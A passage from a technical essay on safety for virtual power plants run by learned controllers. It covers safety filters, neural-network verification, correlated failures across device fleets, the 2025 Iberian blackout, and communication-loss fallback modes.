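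For transmission lines, the equivalent of R is a table showing what share of each redirected megawatt flows over each line. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) compared such a table's predicted flows with full calculations for 200 random changes in dispatch. The 95th percentile of the largest errors was 6.64 MW, and the paper recommends a margin of 10.24 MW. With that margin, a filter would treat a 500 MW line as full at about 490 MW. The margin holds for changes of up to 300 MW at a time, beyond which the error grows faster than the change. The software also has to recalculate the table whenever a line goes out of service.

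Some filters replace the hand-written model with a learned one. *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) trains a model to predict the voltage at every bus from the controllers' observations and actions, then searches for the closest action whose predicted voltages are acceptable. The developer doesn't need a map of the network, but the filter depends on training data just as the controller does. If both were trained on data from the same mild year, a heatwave could cause errors in both.

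*HetGPS* (2026), a system for car charging, uses a fixed table of linear sensitivities and adds a learned correction for what the table misses. Its developers rebuild the table from the new network's data when they move the system to another feeder, because the old values would be wrong there. In the main evaluation, however, they set the filter's internal margin to zero, which left no buffer against any remaining prediction error.

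In *Hierarchical Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boundary for Spatio-Temporal Vehicle-to-Grid Scheduling*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) solve the full power-flow equations inside the controller. The policy chooses some quantities, a numerical solver finds the rest, and a correction step moves the result back within the limits. They report a violation rate near zero on simulated networks of up to 141 buses. As with the simpler filters, this result depends on the solver having correct line data.

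Even a perfect model leaves a filter short-sighted if it looks only one step ahead. Suppose a battery fills up by 11:00 without breaking any limit. At 13:00 the neighbours' panels push the voltage to 1.06, and the battery has no room left to absorb the surplus. Hao and colleagues distinguish states that are safe now from states from which the policy will stay safe. They train a function F to tell them apart, using

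F(x) = s(x) + γ × (1 − s(x)) × E[F(next state)],

where s(x) is 0 if state x is within all limits and approaches 1 as violations grow. If s can only be 0 or 1 and the system is predictable, F equals γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.99, a violation 20 steps ahead gives 0.82 and a future without violations gives 0. They tested the idea on emergency braking and four other control problems, none of them a power network.

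For car charging, Yan and colleagues derive a look-ahead rule by hand. In each step, a car must take at least the energy it still needs minus the most it could receive in later steps. If it needs 25 kWh and has three more hours at 7 kW after this one, it must take at least 25 − 21 = 4 kWh this hour. But if the voltage limit allows only 2 kWh, no command satisfies both rules, and the designer must decide in advance which to relax. In its trial, EnergyHub favoured the drivers by making the limit on the group soft.

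An operating envelope makes the filter much simpler, because the network company does the network calculation and the aggregator's filter only has to cut p to the permitted value, which doesn't require R. Errors in the company's model remain, but the droop rule in the inverter can reduce their effect on voltage. With the export cut to 0.04 and a true R of 0.6, the droop rule described earlier would lower the voltage from 1.054 to about 1.041. On this evidence, combining all three seems most practical, since the envelope and the filter act before a violation and the droop rule responds to the actual voltage.

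Learned controllers can also use voltage measurements as feedback. *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) combines a pretrained neural network with repeated voltage measurements and tests the method on a simulated 20 kV network, using solar and demand data at ten-second intervals.

### Proving limits in advance

Testing a neural network on 5,000 days shows only how it behaves on those days, while formal verification is an attempt to prove a statement about every possible input within a stated range, such as "for any solar output between zero and the maximum, the commanded export never exceeds 0.6".

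A tiny network shows how this works. It has one input x between 0 and 1, two neurons, h₁ = max(0, x − 0.5) and h₂ = max(0, 0.5 − x), and an output y = h₁ + h₂. The function max(0, z) is called a ReLU, and most networks in this field use it. The graph of y against x is a V with a maximum of 0.5.

Interval bounds carry a range through the network one layer at a time. If x lies between 0 and 1, then h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.5, so y is at most 1. This bound is too loose to prove that y stays below 0.6, because the method allows both neurons to reach 0.5 together when one is always zero. Splitting the range at 0.5 gives a tighter bound. For x from 0 to 0.5, h₁ is zero, so y is at most 0.5. For x from 0.5 to 1, h₂ is zero and y is again at most 0.5. These two quick calculations prove that y stays below 0.6 over the whole range.

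Linear bounds are tighter because they depend on x. Over the whole range, h₁ is at most 0.5x and h₂ is at most 0.5(1 − x). Adding these gives y ≤ 0.5 without splitting. A leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it can process tens of thousands of pieces of the input range at once on a graphics processor.

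Mixed-integer search finds the exact worst case. It gives each neuron a variable b that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For a neuron whose input z lies between −0.5 and 0.5, four conditions reproduce the ReLU exactly:

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z;
- h ≤ 0.5 × b;
- h ≤ z + 0.5 × (1 − b).

These force h to equal z if b = 1 and zero if b = 0. An optimiser then searches for the input and the on-off pattern that make y as large as possible. Two neurons have only four patterns, but 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰. The optimiser can rule out most of them in large groups, but the search soon becomes too slow as networks grow. The description of α,β-CROWN in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) mentions mixed-integer search only for smaller networks.

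Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) say that their paper, *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, was the first to apply these methods to power systems. Their neural networks classified operating conditions as safe or unsafe on test grids of 9, 14 and 162 buses. They used mixed-integer search to identify whole regions in which the classification could not change, and to find adversarial examples, where a small change in the input flips the classification.

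A year later, in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) studied neural networks that imitate an optimiser and set the output of power stations, on grids of up to 300 buses. The proven worst violations were up to ten times larger than the worst found by conventional methods. They occurred at the edges of the input range, which random sampling seldom reaches. Training on a wider range than the one that had to be safe reduced these violations. A VPP developer could do the same with temperature or solar output.

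The equations of an alternating-current grid are harder to verify because they multiply voltages and currents. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) used the true non-linear equations to bound the largest error a learned grid model could make, for grids of 14, 57, 118 and 200 buses. Its method often gave far tighter bounds than a leading commercial optimiser.

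Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, worked with grids of up to 793 buses. Their neural networks are small, with three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons each and half of the weights set to zero during training. They added a quick linear bound on the worst violation to the training objective, so that the network learned to reduce its worst case along with its average error. After training, they ran α,β-CROWN repeatedly with different thresholds. If it proved that no violation exceeded the threshold, they lowered it, and if it found a counter-example or ran out of time, they raised it. The final figure is always a valid upper bound, though it may be well above the true worst case if time ran out.

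One of the two verified designs predicts the voltage at every bus, so the proof can cover all the operating limits. The other predicts only the generator settings and leaves the rest to a conventional solver. The verifier can't analyze the solver's repeated calculations, so the proof for that design covers only the generators.

A proof of this kind can limit violations without ruling them out. For the design that sets the generators, training with the worst-case bound reduced the largest generator voltage violation to at most 0.1 p.u. on all the grids and to zero on the 118-bus grid. If the upper limit is 1.05 p.u., a violation of 0.1 p.u. would mean a voltage of 1.15 p.u.

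In their proof, Giraud and colleagues let each load vary between 60% and 100% of its nominal value, so the proof doesn't cover record demand above 100% or a neighbourhood that exports power at noon, where the load is negative. It also assumes that the line data and grid layout are fixed. The design that predicts every voltage doesn't match the actual loads exactly, so the verified state is close to the real one but not identical. The paper accepts a mismatch of up to 1% across the system, which could be about 132 MW on the 793-bus grid, where the nominal load is 13,218 MW.

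Bound propagation is also used outside neural networks. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) applies interval bounds directly to a simplified grid optimisation problem to bound its best possible result and identify cases with no acceptable solution.

All of these verified neural networks handle a single moment on a transmission test grid. None of them controls batteries over a day on a local grid, where the charge left at 18:00 depends on every earlier command. A droop rule needs much less proof because it has one input and one output, so an engineer can read its largest possible response off the curve. The combined behaviour of many inverters still needs analysis. A one-line check that cuts commands to the limit keeps a neural network of any size within an operating envelope, so the network does not need to be verified for this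 purpose.

Verification could be more useful for the filter than for the controller. A filter that relies on a learned voltage model must allow for the model's largest possible error, which Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis bound. If the model never predicts a voltage more than 0.006 too low, a filter that keeps the predicted voltage at or below 1.044 will keep the true voltage at or below 1.05. The proof would still use the value of R in the utility's records, and only a measurement on the street would show whether the actual cable differs.

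## When many devices do the same thing at once

Droop rules protect individual houses and operating envelopes protect individual streets, but the grid as a whole also has a limit on how fast total supply or demand can change, because reserves need time to respond. If 100,000 devices switch in the same minute, they can exceed that limit even though each one stays within its own ratings.

Devices may switch together because they receive the same signal, such as a price that drops at midnight, or because they run the same software, so that one bad update or biased model affects them all. Learned controllers can worsen the effects of both. A grid fault may also disturb the voltage at thousands of houses, whose inverters then disconnect as designed. This can happen without any learned controller, and it is the mechanism with the best field evidence.

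### One price and 100,000 chargers

If 100,000 car chargers of 7 kW start when a cheap tariff begins, demand jumps by 700 MW. This jump could happen every night, and it is nearly as large as the loss of the two Callide units in Queensland in 2021.

A random delay removes the jump. If each charger waits a random time between zero and ten minutes, about 10,000 of them start in each minute and demand rises by 70 MW a minute. The number starting in any given minute has a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 95 chargers, or 0.7 MW, so the ramp is almost smooth. The chargers don't have to communicate with each other or a server.

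In Britain, the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require new private chargers to have a random delay of up to ten minutes by default, which drivers can override. Chargers must also allow the maximum delay to be extended remotely to 30 minutes, which would reduce the ramp in the example to about 23 MW a minute. The case for the rule rests mainly on calculations like this. Its effect is hard to measure in the field because a successful delay makes national demand rise only a little more gently, while many other things are also changing.

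The delay spreads out the start of charging but doesn't reduce the final demand. After ten minutes all 700 MW is on, and a street transformer with 20 of these chargers is supplying them with 140 kW. Drivers wait five minutes on average, so they each lose only about 0.6 kWh of cheap charging if the low price ends at a fixed time.

The delay can be more of a problem for an aggregator. If it has sold a 700 MW reduction starting at 18:00 and its chargers switch off at random times over the next ten minutes, it falls short by about 58 MWh. Starting at 17:50 solves this for an evening peak. Starting early doesn't help with a service that has to correct the grid's frequency within seconds, because nobody knows ten minutes ahead when the frequency will drop.

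### Forecasts that change the price they predict

Random delays also can't prevent too many batteries from choosing the same hour. Consider a market in which the evening price would be $300 per megawatt-hour without home batteries, and each 100 MW that they supply lowers it by $20. The aggregators discharge more when they expect a higher price. Together they supply

S = k × (forecast price − 100) megawatts,

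or nothing if the forecast is below $100. The actual price is then 300 − 0.2 × S.

With k = 4 and a forecast of $300, the batteries supply 800 MW and the price drops to $140. If the aggregators use that price as the next day's forecast, they supply only 160 MW and the price rises to $268. The following day it is about $166. The price alternates above and below $211, but its gap from $211 shrinks by a fifth each day, so the swings die out.

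If the fleets grow by half, k rises to 6 and the swings no longer die out. A forecast of $300 brings 1,200 MW of supply, which lowers the price to $60. The next day nobody discharges, the price returns to $300, and the two-day cycle repeats indefinitely. Each day the gap is multiplied by −0.2k, so once k exceeds 5 the swings grow until, on some days, no batteries discharge.

An aggregator would not discover this instability by testing its own software. If five equal aggregators make up the total, each has a k of 1.2, which alone would shrink the gap by 76% a day. The instability appears only when all five respond to the same forecast, and it can arise without any change to the software if their customers buy more batteries.

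One remedy is to move the forecast only halfway towards the latest price each day. With k = 6, the gap is then multiplied each day by 1 − 0.5 × (1 + 1.2) = −0.1, so the swings almost vanish within two days. However, the forecast also responds more slowly to real changes. If a heatwave raises the price by $200, the forecast reflects only half of the rise on the first day. A model trained on many months of prices damps the swings in a similar way, but it also takes longer to reflect growth in the fleets.

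A better remedy is for the aggregators to submit bids that state how much they will supply at each price. The market operator can then find the price at which supply equals demand, which is about $191 with k = 6. This requires the fleets to take part in the market's dispatch instead of reacting to the price on their own.

Training with RL can introduce the same error. If the simulator replays last year's prices, discharging a battery never lowers the price, so the controller learns to discharge as much as possible in the most expensive hour. If five companies train their controllers this way, all five will probably discharge in the same hour. When one company retrains its controller, the other four controllers face a distribution shift that changes in the weather don't explain.

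The car-charging and 12-device simulations in the previous section provide little evidence about this problem, because their controllers shared observations or a reward during training and competing aggregators would not. Field evidence of independently trained controllers disrupting one another is also lacking, which is unsurprising because the largest published trials involve a few buildings. The closest field case, the conflicting signals in AEMO's VPP trial, does not show a conflict between learned policies.

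### The same model in every home

Aggregators rely on errors cancelling out across a fleet. If a model predicts the response of n homes, and each prediction has an error with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the total error is

σ × √(n × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two homes. For 10,000 homes with σ = 0.5 kW and independent errors (ρ = 0), the total error is only 50 kW. With a correlation of 0.01, it is about 500 kW. With 0.1, it is nearly 1.6 MW, or 8% of the output of a fleet delivering 2 kW per home.

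A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice by comparing a few homes, yet it makes the fleet's error ten times larger. Adding homes does little to reduce the error relative to the fleet's output. Quadrupling the fleet would halve this relative error if the homes' errors were independent, but with a correlation of 0.01 it can't fall below 0.05 kW per home.

Devices that share a model make correlated errors because the model makes the same mistake wherever the same conditions occur. If it underestimates air conditioning use above 40 °C, it does so for every home in a city on the same afternoon. Separate models can also share errors if they use the same weather forecast. For example, a forecast that misjudges the thickness of one cloud over Adelaide could make their predictions wrong across the whole city.

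Software updates, like the firmware upgrades in AEMO's trial, are a more abrupt form of the same problem. A new learned model is harder to check than a new setting, because an engineer can compare settings line by line but can't tell from two sets of neural network weights how the models' behavior will differ. The new model may behave exactly like the old one on mild days and differ only in a heatwave.

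### Rooftop solar that disconnects with a power station

An inverter disconnects when the voltage or frequency it measures leaves a set range, which protects equipment and line workers. But a fault on a transmission line can disturb the voltage across a region, so inverters there may disconnect within the same second even if they don't communicate with each other.

AEMO plans for a "distributed PV contingency", which its *Australia leads the world with rooftop solar installations* defines as the rooftop solar that could disconnect unexpectedly at the same time as a large coal or gas unit. If a 250 MW unit trips while rooftop panels are producing 1,700 MW, and the fault disconnects 20% of them (an invented figure), the grid loses 590 MW instead of 250 MW. The contingency therefore grows with rooftop solar output, even though the largest power station stays the same size.

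WattClarity (2024) reproduces a warning for South Australia. At 1:41 on 15 February 2024, AEMO forecast that rooftop solar output would peak at 1,737 MW that afternoon. It put the secure limit at 1,796 MW, 59 MW above the forecast, but still announced that the combined risk exceeded secure thresholds from 12:30 to 14:00. AEMO did not explain why in the notice, but it presumably allowed a margin for error. A margin would make sense because a 5% error in the register of installed panels would alone amount to about 90 MW.

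This was the lowest of three levels of notice. At the first, AEMO asks the market to respond. At the second, it announces that it has taken action, which can include cancelling planned line outages, restricting large generators, or telling pumped hydro plants and large batteries to use more power. It has rooftop solar turned down only at the third level. AEMO cancelled this warning at 5:10, more than six hours before the latest time it expected to have to step in. It describes turning down rooftop solar as a last resort that it has used very rarely, and only in South Australia.

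A disturbance two days before the warning shows that demand can disappear too. WattClarity's *Final incident report on the power system incident of 13th February 2024* quotes AEMO's finding that about 424 MW of rooftop solar disconnected, along with 1,294 MW of electricity use. Net demand therefore fell by 870 MW. An operator who saw only that fall would not have known about the lost solar generation. If the appliances had come back on before the panels, net demand would have risen above its original level.

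Europe has seen larger losses. New Power's *Wild fire caused European ‘grid split’ event in July* reports that an estimated 3.8 GW of small and medium-sized generation disconnected in Spain and Portugal on 24 July 2021, when the European grid briefly split. Great Britain has a long-running programme to change the settings of such generators so they stay connected during disturbances.

### Small generators in the Iberian blackout

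On 28 April 2025, high voltage caused a cascade of disconnections that blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation by ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, attributes the collapse to several interacting factors, including small generators connected to local networks, mostly rooftop solar. The protection that disconnects their inverters follows fixed settings rather than a learned policy.

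In the 57 seconds before the first large trip, net demand on Spain's local networks rose by about 317 MW. The panel's earlier factual report left open whether small generators had disconnected, customers had used more electricity, or both, according to Modern Power Systems. The final report attributes part of the rise to rooftop panels whose overvoltage protection had tripped, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. This finding is based on data from two inverter manufacturers, which showed a clear correlation between rising transmission voltage and inverters tripping.

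These trips probably helped to push the voltage higher still, even though each inverter was responding correctly to the voltage at its own house. Switching off a solar inverter lowers the voltage on its street, but together the trips had the opposite effect on the Spanish transmission grid. ENTSO-E explains that local networks drew more power from the transmission grid once their own generation had gone. Higher voltage also made some appliances use more. As a result, some transmission lines carried less power, and their voltage rose because a lightly loaded high-voltage line produces more reactive power than it absorbs.

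Small inverters were also sensitive to high voltage while the transmission grid was still within acceptable limits, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*. So a transmission operator watching its own voltages could have seen nothing out of range while rooftop panels were already disconnecting.

The small generators' contribution is hard to estimate. According to pv magazine, local network companies had no actual production data for units below 1 MW, and the two manufacturers supplied theirs voluntarily and only as totals. If the whole 317 MW was lost rooftop solar, it made up about an eighth of the roughly 2.5 GW that disconnected before Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. More panels may have tripped as the voltage climbed during the last 20 seconds or so. These figures don't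 support Power Magazine's description of the small generators' role as "massive". Its description elsewhere of a meaningful contribution seems fairer.

The panel recommends that small solar inverters be able to stay connected during high voltage, and that operators and manufacturers urgently study how unmonitored units behave. In an emergency, automatic schemes that disconnect neighbourhoods to reduce demand can also disconnect the solar panels there. If a neighbourhood is exporting 5 MW, cutting it off makes the shortage 5 MW worse, so the panel suggests blocking the disconnection when power is flowing outwards. It also recommends clear rules for reconnecting rooftop solar after a blackout, because too much solar coming back at once can cause a small, newly restarted part of the grid to collapse.

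### AI controllers that depend on one another

Learned components inside a single control system can also fail together. *Organising AI for safety* (Gazos, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) examines this possibility for microgrids, which are local groups of generators, batteries and loads that act as one unit and can separate from the main grid. The team of sociologists and computer scientists reviewed research published up to July 2022 and ran no experiments, so their analysis identifies ways a system could fail but not how likely each is.

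They looked for structural vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses in how the system is built that exist even without a storm or an attack. They asked how complex the interactions between parts are, how much slack there is to intervene, where control is located, how quickly conditions and equipment change, and how well the controllers can adapt. Much of this comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are most likely where complex interactions combine with tight coupling, meaning that one event follows another with little time to intervene.

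By these criteria, AI has mixed effects. A good demand forecast gives other controllers time to prepare, which loosens the coupling, but several functions depend on the same forecast, so an error spreads to all of them. Learned fault detection can recognise more types of fault than a fixed rule, but it needs retraining whenever someone adds or removes a generator, and a large model may take too long to respond. Gazos and colleagues therefore see a need for simpler, faster devices alongside it, though these make the system more complex.

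The third function is energy management, which determines what each battery and load should do. One central controller can coordinate everything, but if it fails, the whole system may stop. Local controllers avoid that but depend on a communication network to keep their decisions consistent. An AI system may also learn from old data which customers have critical demand, then keep favouring those customers during a shortage after their needs have changed.

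The review's most useful finding concerns systems that use AI for several of these functions at once. The energy manager relies on the forecast and on fault detection, and both depend in turn on what the energy manager does. The reviewed research considered each AI component separately and did not discuss what happens when they interact. Even if every component works reliably, their interaction could produce a dangerous feedback loop.

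A VPP could develop such a loop through its training data. If it discharges 40 MW every hot evening and the forecasting model trains on the resulting net demand, the model's forecasts for hot evenings will be 40 MW too low when the batteries don't run. The energy manager may then leave the batteries idle because the forecast peak is low, and actual demand will be 40 MW above the forecast. After the next retraining, the forecast may swing back. The developer can prevent this by adding the batteries' output back to the demand records before training. To do that, somebody responsible for the forecast has to know what the dispatch software did.

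Gazos and colleagues recommend mapping and monitoring these dependencies, and having a conventional controller ready to take over from an AI one. The system should also be able to stop safely so that people can examine it, and whoever retrains a model should check whether the system's goals have changed. Conformal prediction can provide reliable uncertainty estimates for neural networks on ordinary days, so the paper is too pessimistic in stating that these networks cannot provide them. Its concern still applies to record-breaking days, when a network's output may not show that the input is unfamiliar.

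### The costs of keeping devices out of step

A ramp limit makes each device change its power gradually. If all 100,000 chargers took ten minutes to climb from zero to 7 kW, demand would rise by the same 70 MW a minute as with random delays. But the usual charging standard doesn't allow a current below 6 amps, or about 1.4 kW on a 230-volt supply. The chargers would start with a jump of nearly 140 MW, so they need a random delay as well. Home batteries can ramp more smoothly, but a slow ramp makes them less useful in the seconds after a power station trips. A designer could apply the limit to price responses and exempt emergency grid services.

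Staged updates limit how many devices a bad release can affect. The vendor might start with 1,000 chargers, which can move demand by only 7 MW, and continue if nothing goes wrong. If a fault affects one device in 500 at random, a group of 1,000 has an 86% chance of including at least one affected device. But if the fault appears only above 40 °C, a trial in April will miss it however many devices take part. Keeping a fifth of the fleet on the old version through the summer would give some protection against such a fault, but the vendor would have to support two versions, and any security flaw in the old one would stay open for longer.

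Using several vendors reduces the size of the worst failure without reducing the expected loss. Suppose each vendor has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a given year. With one vendor, there is a 2% chance of losing control of the whole fleet. With five equal and independent vendors, the chance that at least one fails is 9.6%, but each failure affects only a fifth of the devices. The grid can absorb five losses of 140 MW on different days more easily than one of 700 MW. However, the aggregator has to maintain and test five connections instead of one, and check that the vendors are independent, since five brands may use the same cloud provider, weather forecast or battery manufacturer.

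Diversity helps much less with grid faults, because inverters from different makers may all disconnect at similar voltages. The Iberian panel's remedy is for inverters to stay connected for longer, but solar panels that continue to export can keep the voltage high for the appliances on their street. The change may also require sending new settings to a very large number of inverters already on roofs, and a mistake in that update could disconnect them all at once.

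## Missing data, lost communications and intrusion

A VPP depends on readings sent from homes to the aggregator's servers and commands sent back, mostly over household Wi-Fi, mobile networks and the public internet. A message can arrive late, repeat an old value, go missing or come from an intruder. These communication and security failures also affect fleets run by fixed rules, but a learned controller can make them harder to notice because it may turn a bad input into an ordinary-looking command.

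### From a faulty meter to a wrong command

Before a controller acts, the software usually combines raw readings into a state estimate, a best estimate of the current condition of the network or fleet. A common method averages the available measurements, weighting each by 1/σ², where σ is that measurement's typical error.

Suppose a voltage meter froze in the morning and still sends 1.01 p.u., while a network model correctly estimates 1.045. If σ is 0.002 for the meter and 0.01 for the model, the meter gets 25 times the weight and the combined estimate is 1.011. With the R of 0.5 from the earlier example, a controller aiming for the 1.05 limit would let the street export another 0.077. The true voltage would rise to 1.084, or 249 volts on a 230-volt network. At the next step the meter would still send 1.01, so the controller would allow even more export.

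Late readings can make a controller overcorrect. Suppose a fleet supplies 30 MW, its target is 40 MW, and at each step the software adds the full gap between the target and the latest reading. If readings arrive one step late, the software adds 10 MW, still reads 30 MW, and adds another 10 MW. Output then swings between 30 and 50 MW indefinitely. If the software corrects only half the gap at each step, the swings die out. In a simulated group of batteries, *Distributed Cooperative Control of BESSs in AC and DC Hybrid Microgrid* (2026) found that a half-second delay caused small voltage oscillations and slowed the controller's convergence.

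When readings go missing, the software has to substitute an estimate. The average reading from the batteries that still report is reasonable if the gaps are random. But if a fifth of the homes stopped reporting because their streets lost power, those homes can't export anything. The fleet that normally supplies 38.25 MW can then supply only 30.6 MW, and the average of the remaining batteries doesn't reflect the loss.

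### Impossible inputs and plausible outputs

Many data loggers record −999 when a sensor fails. If the solar formula from the forecasting section uses that value as the temperature, it gives an output of 18,336 MW for 5,000 MW of panels in sunlight of 800 W/m². Anyone looking at the result would notice an error this large.

Many neural networks end with a function that keeps the result within a permitted range, such as 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which always lies between 0 and 1. This is sensible design, but even an impossible input then produces a result within that range. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a battery will respond, using z = 2 − 0.05 × (T − 25). At 25 °C the probability is 88%. At −999 °C it is 100% to more than twenty decimal places, although the input contains no information about the battery. A decision tree would probably treat the same reading as a very cold day and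 return an ordinary winter value.

A prediction range doesn't solve this, because conformal prediction assumes the new day resembles the calibration days, and a day with a broken sensor may not. The software therefore has to check the data before they reach the model.

### Checking the data

Plausibility checks flag values outside a physical range, changes that are too fast, readings that never change, and combinations that make no sense, such as solar output at midnight. Each check needs exceptions. For example, it is normal for a solar meter to read zero for ten hours at night.

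The limits are hardest to set for extreme weather. Queensland's peak demand in January 2024 was about 9% above the previous record. A check that discarded anything more than 5% above the old record would have rejected correct readings when they mattered most. It is safer to flag such a value and confirm it with another source.

Redundant measurements can supply that confirmation. In the frozen meter example, the meter and the model differ by 0.035, which is 3.4 times the difference their usual errors would produce, so a simple comparison would raise an alarm. With three independent readings, the software can use the middle one and tolerate a single false value. If the three meters share a modem, however, one modem failure can affect all three readings.

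In *Holonic Graceful Transitions Across Centralized, Decentralized, Distributed, and Local Control* (Rafy, Patari and Srivastava, 2026), each controller calculates an anomaly score from its own data and uses its neighbours' reports to estimate whether a disturbance has spread. A high anomaly score at one device puts only that device under local control, while evidence from neighbours can bring a whole zone under a temporary leader. The system also scores each communication link by its delivered packets, delays and missed messages. A frozen meter would score well on this measure because its messages arrive on time, so the anomaly check has to catch it.

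Rafy and colleagues ran their controllers on small Raspberry Pi computers connected to a simulated grid. During a simulated cyberattack, the response was confined to the affected device. This was a laboratory test of voltage control, and data from a street of occupied homes would be messier.

### When commands stop arriving

A device in a house receives nothing both when the server sends no messages and when the link is broken. Someone therefore has to choose the device's fallback mode and the signal that triggers it in advance.

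Command expiry is the simplest trigger for fallback. Each command carries an end time, so a device told to discharge until 20:00 stops at 20:00 even if no other message gets through. Many systems also use a heartbeat, a regular message that confirms the link is working. After a set number of missed heartbeats, the device switches to its fallback mode.

A longer timeout causes fewer false alarms but leaves devices following outdated commands for longer when communication fails. If a network loses 5% of messages at random and the server sends one a minute to each device, switching to fallback after three misses in a row would cause about 1,700 false alarms a day in a fleet of 10,000. Waiting for five misses would cut that to about four a day but add two minutes to the response to a real outage. Real losses come in bursts, so a real fleet would probably need an even longer timeout.

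South Australia uses a default export limit for inverters that lose communications. Homes there can choose a flexible export limit of up to 10 kW per phase, which the network company updates over the internet, according to SA Power Networks' *Solar Flexible Exports*. The South Australian Department for Energy and Mining explains that an inverter automatically applies a lower limit if communications fail, and its *Dynamic Exports fact sheet* (2023) gives that limit as 1.5 kW if nobody restores the link within a reasonable time. The owner is responsible for keeping the system connected, though the network company has said it will warn owners about long outages.

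The default export limit protects the street's network but wastes solar power, and it could also make many homes cut their exports at once. If an internet provider failed at noon while 100,000 such homes were each exporting 5 kW, and all their inverters dropped to 1.5 kW together, the grid would lose 350 MW. Giving homes different timeouts would spread the loss over time.

Stored defaults also matter in emergencies. In New South Wales, orders to reduce rooftop exports travel over the internet, according to *NSW Emergency Backstop Project Update* (2025). An offline inverter can't receive the order, so only a limit already stored in it can hold its exports down. BSGIP's *CSIP AUS v1.2 explainer* (2025), a guide to the Australian communication rules, distinguishes losing the link to the utility's server from losing the link between the customer's gateway and the device. In the second case, the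 gateway may have the right limit but be unable to pass it on, so the inverter needs its own timer.

### Hold, stop or revert to local control

Every fallback is unsafe in some situation. Holding the last command keeps a VPP steady through a short loss of communication. But if the link fails just before an evening event while the fleet is still charging, the batteries will keep drawing power when they should be supplying it. If the example fleet drew 38.25 MW instead of supplying it, the grid would have 76.5 MW less than planned.

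Stopping can be risky. A fleet that stops in the middle of an event has the same effect as a power station that trips, and a heat pump that stops on a freezing night leaves the house cold.

With local control, an inverter follows its droop rule or a battery serves its own household. This usually protects the voltage, but voltage is a poor indicator of the load on the transformer. Twenty cars charging on a street can overload the transformer while the voltage at every house stays within limits. Local voltage also doesn't show what the wider grid needs, which was part of the problem in the Iberian blackout.

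Combining fallback behaviors is usually better than relying on one. A battery might hold its last command for a few minutes, then move gradually to a stored default, keeping the customer's backup reserve throughout. A car charger could fall back to slow charging instead of stopping. Rafy and colleagues add a minimum time in each mode, so that an unreliable link doesn't switch a device back and forth, and they limit how far a command can move in one step. In their local mode, the inverter responds to voltage only outside a set band. This mode relies on the local voltage sensor, so it can't correct a false reading.

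Devices can also coordinate with neighbours when the central server is out of reach. In simulation, several broken links did not significantly affect the hybrid microgrid controller mentioned above. But in the simulation in *A Connectively Stable and Robust DAPI Control Scheme* (2025), cutting the link between two generators made them take longer to settle and share the load less accurately under every controller tested. Neither system used a learned policy.

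### Why storms make this worse

A storm can bring down power and telephone lines together. Home routers need electricity, and a mobile mast without mains power runs only as long as its backup supply lasts. Communications are therefore most likely to fail when the grid is also short of power, so an average availability figure is misleading.

If a storm cuts off the electricity to 20% of the example fleet and only the internet to another 15%, the homes without grid power can't help, which leaves 30.6 MW. If the homes without internet also stay idle, the fleet supplies about 24.9 MW. The aggregator can recover the other 5.7 MW by sending a schedule to every battery before the storm arrives. But a stored schedule can't respond to changes, such as the early peak in Queensland in January 2024. An instruction to save charge for backup also has to arrive before the link fails.

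A device can't use a learned controller that runs on a remote server when the connection fails. EcoFlow (2026), a battery manufacturer, states that its home batteries keep working without the internet, but that its "AI Mode" needs the cloud and isn't available in local operation. If a storm cut the internet connection, the customer would depend on the simpler rules in the battery, so the developer has to test those rules as carefully as the learned controller.

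Local equipment can keep supplying power when the surrounding grid fails. Culler and colleagues describe a microgrid in Hot Springs, North Carolina, with 2 MW of solar panels and a 4.4 MWh battery. After Hurricane Helene flooded the local substation in 2024, the microgrid supplied the town centre for 143 hours. A microgrid can run separately from the main grid, but an ordinary VPP sells power to that grid, so it would need extra equipment to do the same.

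### The Viasat outage

None of the incidents described here began with a learned model. On 24 February 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, an attack disabled satellite modems across Europe. Viasat, the American company whose network the intruder entered, says the attack disconnected the modems from the network but did not permanently disable them.

The outage affected 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon, with a total capacity of 11 GW. Enercon lost remote monitoring and control, but the turbines kept generating in automatic mode, according to an Enercon statement quoted by The Stack. Culler and colleagues say all the turbines were in Germany, but Enercon's statement refers to central Europe. Germany's cybersecurity office expected no effect on grid stability because the network operators had other means of communication, Power Technology reported.

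Reconnecting the turbines took weeks. On 22 March, 677 wind farms were back online and 618 were not, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* (2022) reported that Enercon had reconnected more than 95% of the turbines by 19 April.

This is encouraging for fallback modes, but a wind turbine is an easy case. It can operate normally without instructions because the wind determines how much it can produce. A battery supporting the grid needs a price, a schedule or a command, and a stored schedule would be badly out of date after eight weeks.

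### The attacks in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, a national cybersecurity team, describes the attacks as purely destructive. They damaged equipment that connected the farms to the local network operators, who could no longer communicate with the farms or control them remotely. The farms kept generating electricity, and the national grid remained stable.

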